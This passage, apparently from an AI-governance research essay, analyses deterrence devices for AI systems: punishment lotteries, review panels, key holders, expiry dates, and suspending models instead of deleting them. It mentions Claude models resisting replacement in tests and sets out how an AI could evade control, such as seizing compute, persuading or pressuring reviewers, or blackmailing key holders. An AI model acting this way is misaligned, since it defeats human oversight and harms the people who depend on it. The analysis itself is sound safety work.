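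The danger of conflict is greatest after the device has been triggered but before the penalty arrives. Suppose an AI's chip licence will expire in a week, leaving it with a payoff of −5, and nothing it does can make that outcome worse for it. If it had a 10% chance of escaping punishment and keeping its computing capacity, for a payoff of 6, trying would raise its expected payoff to −3.9, however much the attempt harmed people. A false alarm would give a previously compliant system the same incentive.

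Smaller penalties for smaller offences would give an AI a reason not to commit larger ones. Goldstein mentions the physicist Leo Szilard's 1955 idea of publishing "price lists" for military acts. A list for AI could match each human city to a computing cluster. Such a list might also help keep a war limited. Human enemies can often agree to spare each other's civilians or stop at a border, but an AI may have no civilians or territory. However, data centres may be in cities, so destroying a cluster could kill people.

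Salib and Goldstein see adjustable penalties as an advantage of giving AI systems rights. But for some offences they recommend penalties that look severe for the harm done. An AI that secretly improves its own abilities may not have hurt anyone yet, so they would base the penalty on how much the violation helps it escape control. This is sensible before the offence, but an AI that had already committed it would have less to lose from going further. They also warn that excessive penalties could make trade impossible, which would remove the AI's main reason to keep the peace.

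### When an assured response buys time

An assured response can also prevent conflict by making it safer to wait. Perimeter supposedly did this by letting a Soviet leader who received a doubtful warning switch the system on instead of launching missiles. Officials who suspected an AI of preparing an attack would face a similar choice.

In the version of Salib and Goldstein's game in which trade is worth 6,000 to each side, humans who attack on a warning get 5,000 if the AI was peaceful and 1,000 if it was about to attack. If they wait, they get 6,000 in the first case and 0 in the second. They should therefore attack if they think the warning is more likely than not to be true. But if they have a response that works even after the AI has struck, and that leaves them with 1,000 instead of 0, waiting is at least as good as attacking, however convincing the warning.

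For this to work, the response has to limit the damage to humans. A device that destroyed the AI after humans had lost everything would still leave them with 0. They would be as tempted as before to strike first, unless they believed the device had already deterred the AI. Perimeter could reassure a leader who wanted to be certain of retaliation, but it could not have saved his country. Chip licences might do more, because an AI that lost its computing power could not continue its attack. Incapacitating the AI in this way seems to give officials a better reason to stay calm than punishing it would.

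If the AI knows that humans can safely wait, it also has less reason to fear a sudden shutdown. This would not do much to reassure a system that expected humans to replace it anyway.

Whether a device makes conflict more or less likely depends mainly on whether it can survive an attack. If it can, the AI gains nothing by attacking it, and humans have time to assess a warning before they respond. If it is powerful but easy to disable, both sides have a reason to hurry, because the AI has to disable it before it fires and humans have to use it before they lose it. A device that could survive an attack when it was installed might become easy to disable as AI systems improve. The most dangerous period might therefore come years after installation, when neither side could be sure that the device still worked.

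## Should the commitment be irrevocable or open to revision?

Humans who install a punishment device today can't know whether it will suit the AI systems that exist in five years, which is a good reason to keep the power to cancel it. But an AI system that knows humans can cancel may seize first and negotiate afterwards. In the retaliation game, calling off the punishment for a seizure raises the AI's payoff from −5 to 6 and humans' payoff from 1 to 4. Both sides gain from that deal, so the threat isn't credible unless something prevents them from making it. A device that nobody can cancel rules out the deal, but it also leaves humans unable to stop a mistaken punishment, and each one lowers their payoff by 9 points.

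Humans do not have to choose either extreme, because deterrence doesn't require certain punishment.

### How much cancellation a threat can survive

Suppose the device punishes 90% of seizures and 2% of systems that comply. Reviewers examine each punishment before it takes effect and cancel a fraction *r* of the deserved ones. An AI that seizes power then faces a 0.9(1 − *r*) chance of punishment, which is enough to deter it as long as reviewers cancel less than about 60% of deserved punishments.

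If the same reviewers catch 90% of false alarms, the false-alarm rate falls from 2% to 0.2%. A device that always deters the AI benefits humans only if the false-alarm rate is below two thirds of *p*, the probability that the AI would seize the capacity without the device. With review, *p* must exceed only 0.3% for humans to benefit, compared with 3% without it, so they could use the device on much more trustworthy systems.

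Reviewers have less room for leniency when the AI has more to gain. If a seizure were worth 12 to the AI instead of 6, the threat would no longer deter it once reviewers spared about 35% of guilty systems.

A bigger difficulty is that reviewers who weighed costs and benefits would cancel every deserved punishment, since humans prefer a payoff of 4 to a payoff of 1. To keep *r* below 60%, the rules would have to let reviewers ask whether the forbidden act happened but not whether punishing it is worthwhile. Even then, reviewers who dread a month without freight may find reasons to doubt the evidence.

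### Leaving the decision to chance

A lottery could cancel punishments instead. Schelling considers the risk of carrying out a threat by accident against someone who has complied, as when a guard dog bites an innocent visitor. If fiercer dogs bite more visitors as well as more burglars, the best dog is just fierce enough to deter burglars. In the retaliation game, a lottery that cancelled 59% of all punishments would leave a 37% chance of punishment for a seizure, which is barely enough to deter one. It would cut the false-alarm rate from 2% to about 0.8%, and the lowest *p* at which humans gain would fall to about 1.2%. Reviewers achieve 0.3% because they can tell most false alarms from real seizures, but nobody can persuade a lottery to cancel a punishment.

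Normally a party has to threaten that it *will* act, because saying that it *may* act admits that it has kept the choice. Schelling describes an exception, "the threat that leaves something to chance", whose outcome lies partly outside the threatener's control. One of his examples is a limited war, which might grow into a general war even if both sides tried to contain it. A review by an independent court might qualify, since the government that made the threat could not be sure what the court would decide. A review by that government would not, because it could choose mercy every time.

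The reason a guilty system escaped punishment also affects how credible later threats are. A system spared by a lottery has learned nothing about its chances next time, just as someone in Schelling's example who survives one round of Russian roulette has no reason to conclude that the game is safe. But officials who deliberately cancel a deserved punishment confirm that they prefer not to punish when they have the choice.

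### When the accused system can argue its case

Human reviewers give the accused system someone to persuade, and AI systems are already good at persuasion. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 people and 18,978 text conversations. In three of them, people rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it with an AI or a human who argued for it, and rated it again. Elite debaters, all at least semifinalists in major international competitions, shifted opinions by 8.3 points more than a neutral chat did. The AI systems shifted opinions by 4.6 points more than the debaters did, even though the debaters had chosen the topics and were paid to prepare.

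The fourth experiment measured behaviour. People could give some of a £1 bonus to the charity Save the Children after talking to an AI or a professional fundraiser. The AI raised the average donation by 21 pence and the fundraisers raised it by 7 pence.

Some details are worrying for anyone designing a review. Among people who had opposed a proposal, 48% supported it after talking to an AI, compared with 24% to 34% after talking to humans, depending on the group. Persuasion depended more on how many checkable claims the persuader made than on how many were accurate, and people mostly could not tell when claims were false.

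The participants were online volunteers with no responsibility for the outcome, and a typical conversation lasted 14 minutes. Trained reviewers with access to evidence and several days to think would presumably be harder to sway. But expertise might not fully protect them. The AI's advantage over human persuaders was 5.4 points among people who knew more about the issue, not much less than the 7.0 points among people who knew less.

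Hackenburg and colleagues also tested an AI limited to human writing speed and length. It did no better than debaters who had practised against the AI that beat them. Limiting an accused system to a short written statement might remove much of its advantage, but the system could still argue about as well as a champion debater. Barring it from addressing the reviewers and letting them see only the evidence would be safer, though it might still reach them through its developer, its customers or the press.

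The AI's effect also fades with time, but perhaps not soon enough. When the researchers contacted participants again 5 to 10 months later, it had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. A punishment could hardly be delayed that long, and the follow-up does not show how much the effect had faded after a week.

A system that runs freight and payments could also put pressure on reviewers, for example by letting hospital deliveries run late and offering to restore them after a pardon. Stephen Fowler, commenting on Nardo (2025), *Proposal for making credible commitments to AIs*, gives people today an "incredibly low" chance of bargaining successfully with hostile systems known to be excellent at manipulation. That is only an opinion, but if it is right, reviewers should have no authority to bargain.

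### When both sides want to drop the commitment

Economists have studied a similar problem in contracts. A contract that creates the right incentives beforehand often requires something wasteful afterwards, and both parties then want to change it. *Self-Revealing Renegotiation* (Attar, Bozzoli and Strausz, 2026) quotes the American judge Benjamin Cardozo, who wrote in 1919 that "those who make a contract, may unmake it", and notes that the parties cannot bind themselves by promising not to renegotiate, because courts generally refuse to enforce such clauses.

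Adding a third party doesn't solve the problem by itself. In slides for *Commitment Through Renegotiation-Proof Contracts under Asymmetric Information*, Gerratana and Koçkesen describe a firm that tries to keep a competitor out of its market by signing a contract to pay a third party extra if it accommodates the competitor instead of fighting it. But once the competitor has entered, fighting is expensive for the firm and earns the third party nothing extra. The firm and the third party can cancel the contract and share the savings, so the threat to fight fails if nothing hinders renegotiation.

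Hidden information can preserve part of the threat. If only the firm knows how much it would save by not fighting, the third party may refuse a new contract because the offer might come from a firm on which it would lose money. Gerratana and Kockesen (2015), in *Commitment without reputation*, work out which contracts survive in this case. In the slides' example, a contract can't force every firm to fight, because those that would save the most by not fighting will always escape it. The competitor gains 2 if the firm doesn't fight and loses 1 if it does, so it stays out only if it thinks a fight is more than two thirds likely.

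Fulghieri and Nagarajan reach a similar conclusion in *Financial Contracts as Lasting Commitments*, which examines firms that take on debt to commit themselves to competing aggressively. Renegotiating the debt may undo the commitment when everyone has the same information, but generally does not when some information is private.

Hidden information would do little to prevent renegotiation with an AI system that runs essential services, because everyone knows that humans want the services back. The slides mention another obstacle that seems more useful. If the parties cannot compensate each other, one of them may have no reason to agree to a change. A reviewer who could not accept anything from the government or the AI system would have less to gain from a pardon.

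Attar and colleagues propose a contract that deters renegotiation without forbidding it. An employer cannot see how hard a worker tries, so it ties pay to results. After the work is done, both would prefer a fixed wage, because it would spare the worker the risk of bad luck. But a worker who expected this change would have less reason to try hard.

Their contract therefore lets the worker respond to a new offer by secretly triggering a coin toss that makes the original contract either better or worse for the worker. The worker sees the result before answering, then keeps the original contract if it improved and accepts the new offer if it got worse. This makes renegotiation so expensive that the employer never tries it. The toss stays secret during the negotiation, but the parties can verify it when the contract takes effect. Attar and colleagues show that existing blockchain tools could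 run the procedure.

Copying this for a punishment device would be perverse, because it would let an AI system profit whenever humans offered it leniency. The general idea is still useful, since officials might be slower to propose a pardon if doing so carried a penalty.

### Delays, keys and expiry dates

A delay before the punishment gives investigators time to find a mistake, but it also gives a guilty system time to influence the reviewers. Suppose investigators have a 20% chance each day of exposing a false alarm, and a guilty system has a 5% chance each day of obtaining a pardon. In ten days, investigators would expose 89% of false alarms and 40% of guilty systems would be pardoned, but the threat could still deter. In 18 days, 60% of guilty systems would be pardoned, and the threat would no longer deter. A short delay therefore seems best, preferably with the system paused in the meantime.

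Dividing the power to cancel a punishment among several people can make the punishment more or less likely, depending on how many must agree. RAND's *Objectives of the United States Military Posture* suggested locks on nuclear weapons that would open only with coded combinations from responsible military commands. Requiring more commands to agree makes an attack less likely, but the same rule applied to cancelling a punishment makes the punishment more likely.

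The table assumes a guilty system has a 48% chance of persuading each reviewer to spare it, and each reviewer has a 90% chance of recognising a false alarm. The 48% is the share of opponents the AI won over in the persuasion experiments. It is a rough stand-in because those people were judging policies rather than evidence.

| Who must agree to cancel | Guilty systems spared | False alarms caught | Does the threat still deter? |
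|---|---|---|---|
| A single reviewer | 48% | 90% | Yes |
| Either of two | 73% | 99% | No |
| Both of two | 23% | 81% | Yes |
| Any two of three | 47% | 97% | Yes |
| All three | 11% | 73% | Yes |

Letting any two of three reviewers cancel the punishment looks best here, because it catches more false alarms than a single reviewer does without sparing more guilty systems. But the calculation assumes that the reviewers decide independently. If the same argument persuaded all of them, three reviewers would be no better than one. And if the system could persuade each reviewer more than half the time, a majority would spare it more often than a single reviewer.

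An expiry date lets humans revise the device before anything has gone wrong, while they still want it, so renewal decisions do not suffer from time inconsistency as pardons do. *On the Value of Commitment with Asymmetric Information* (Salanie and Rey, 1996) offers some theoretical support. In its model of a long relationship in which one party has private information, short-term contracts that the parties can renegotiate can be as efficient as renegotiation-proof long-term ones. However, the model covers two parties who contract with each other, not a threat against an outsider.

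An AI system could wait for the device to expire. *Demonstrating Restraint* raises the same problem with escrow, since a state could keep its promise until it recovered its deposit and then break it. One remedy in the paper is for the state to deposit something it can keep using, such as AI chips that it houses abroad and operates remotely, so the deposit never has to end. Humans could decide whether to renew a punishment device long before each term ends. Any punishment already triggered would have to continue after the expiry date, or a system could seize the capacity on the last day and escape punishment.

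### Milder and reversible penalties

A smaller penalty reduces the harm from mistakes. Schelling shows that threatening a fraction of a penalty with certainty is equivalent to threatening the whole penalty with a probability equal to that fraction, provided both sides' losses shrink in proportion. A device that punishes 90% of seizures and 2% of compliant systems could therefore deter with a penalty about 41% as severe. Humans would then lose about 3.7 points from a false alarm instead of 9.

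But with such a mild penalty, the threat would fail if reviewers pardoned even a few guilty systems. Designers can use the gap between the 90% chance of punishment and the 36% that deterrence requires to make the penalty milder or the review more lenient, but they cannot use all of it for both. A milder penalty may also not reduce the losses in proportion, because half a payment system may be of little use.

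A commitment could also punish a model in a way that people can reverse, by suspending it and keeping its weights instead of deleting them. In *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* (4 November 2025), Anthropic promised to keep the weights of every publicly released model, and of every model it uses extensively inside the company from then on, for at least as long as the company exists. Zvi writes in *Anthropic Commits To Model Weight Preservation* that these steps go beyond anything he had seen at other AI companies.

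The pledge concerns retirement, but one of its reasons also applies to punishment. Because some Claude models have resisted replacement in tests, Anthropic hopes that models will find retirement less concerning if it isn't final. It also interviews models about their retirement but does not promise to act on their preferences. According to Anthropic's *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3*, that model, which the company retired on 5 January 2026, was the first to go through the full process.

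If preserving a model's weights makes shutdown less alarming, it may also make shutdown a weaker threat. Suppose the AI in the retaliation game gets a payoff of −2 if it is suspended and −5 if it is deleted. Replacing deletion with suspension raises the probability of punishment needed to deter the AI from 36% to 50%, and lowers the maximum share of guilty systems that reviewers can spare from 60% to 44%. But suspension also makes mistakes less harmful. If restoring a wrongly suspended system halved the humans' loss to 4.5 points, a false-alarm rate of 0.2% would be acceptable for a system with only a 0.15% chance of seizing the capacity.

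Unlike deletion, suspension also leaves officials tempted to relent, since they can restart the model and have a reason to do so every day that freight and payments are down. A suspension would therefore need its own way to prevent an early restart, such as a fixed term during which a court or another country held the only copy of the weights.

Suspension still seems the better automatic penalty. Being able to correct a mistake is worth losing some deterrence, especially when nobody knows how much AI systems care about deletion. But Anthropic's pledge binds the company only weakly. The announcement mentions no penalty for breaking the pledge, which lasts only as long as the company does and so offers no protection if the company fails.

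### Who should hold the power to cancel?

The pledges that AI companies dropped suggest that the people who made the threat are a poor choice to hold the power to revise it. Anyone who loses money or votes when the system stops is also a poor choice, which rules out its developer and probably the minister responsible for freight. The holders need enough technical knowledge to recognise a false alarm. The AI system also has to trust them, because it has less reason to comply if it expects them to ignore evidence of its innocence.

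Proposals for keeping promises *to* AI systems face a similar problem. In the comments on Nardo's proposal, one contributor describes a foundation whose trustees would have a legal duty to represent AI systems' interests. Another would have one party hold the money and a separate group decide whether the conditions for paying it have been met, so that the group could not profit from its decision. Nardo now thinks credibility would come mostly from particular people's record of keeping promises, and less from legal or cryptographic mechanisms. That may be right, but such people may have little experience of imposing punishments that hurt their own country.

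The designers must also decide what happens if the people who can stop a punishment die. If the punishment goes ahead unless they cancel it, their deaths make the device irrevocable, and any false alarm leads to punishment. If it needs their approval, their deaths protect the AI system, which gives a guilty system a reason to kill them. Punishing unless they cancel is safer for them, because an innocent system needs them alive to correct mistakes and a guilty one needs them alive to grant a pardon. It also resembles the appeal procedure in the AI Kill Switch Act, under which an order stays in force while the company contests it. Naming successors in different places would make it more likely that someone could still correct a mistake.

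Captured holders are more dangerous than dead ones, because whoever controls them can cancel a deserved punishment. An AI system might do this without physically capturing anyone, by blackmailing holders or imitating their voices. Holders could guard against this by meeting in person to cancel, and each could have a second code that appears to work but signals coercion. These precautions would also make a false alarm slower to correct.

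If the holders disagree, the default takes effect. If that default is deletion, a disagreement over the evidence could lead to the deletion of an innocent system. A better rule would suspend the system and keep its weights until the holders, or their successors, agreed on what it had done.
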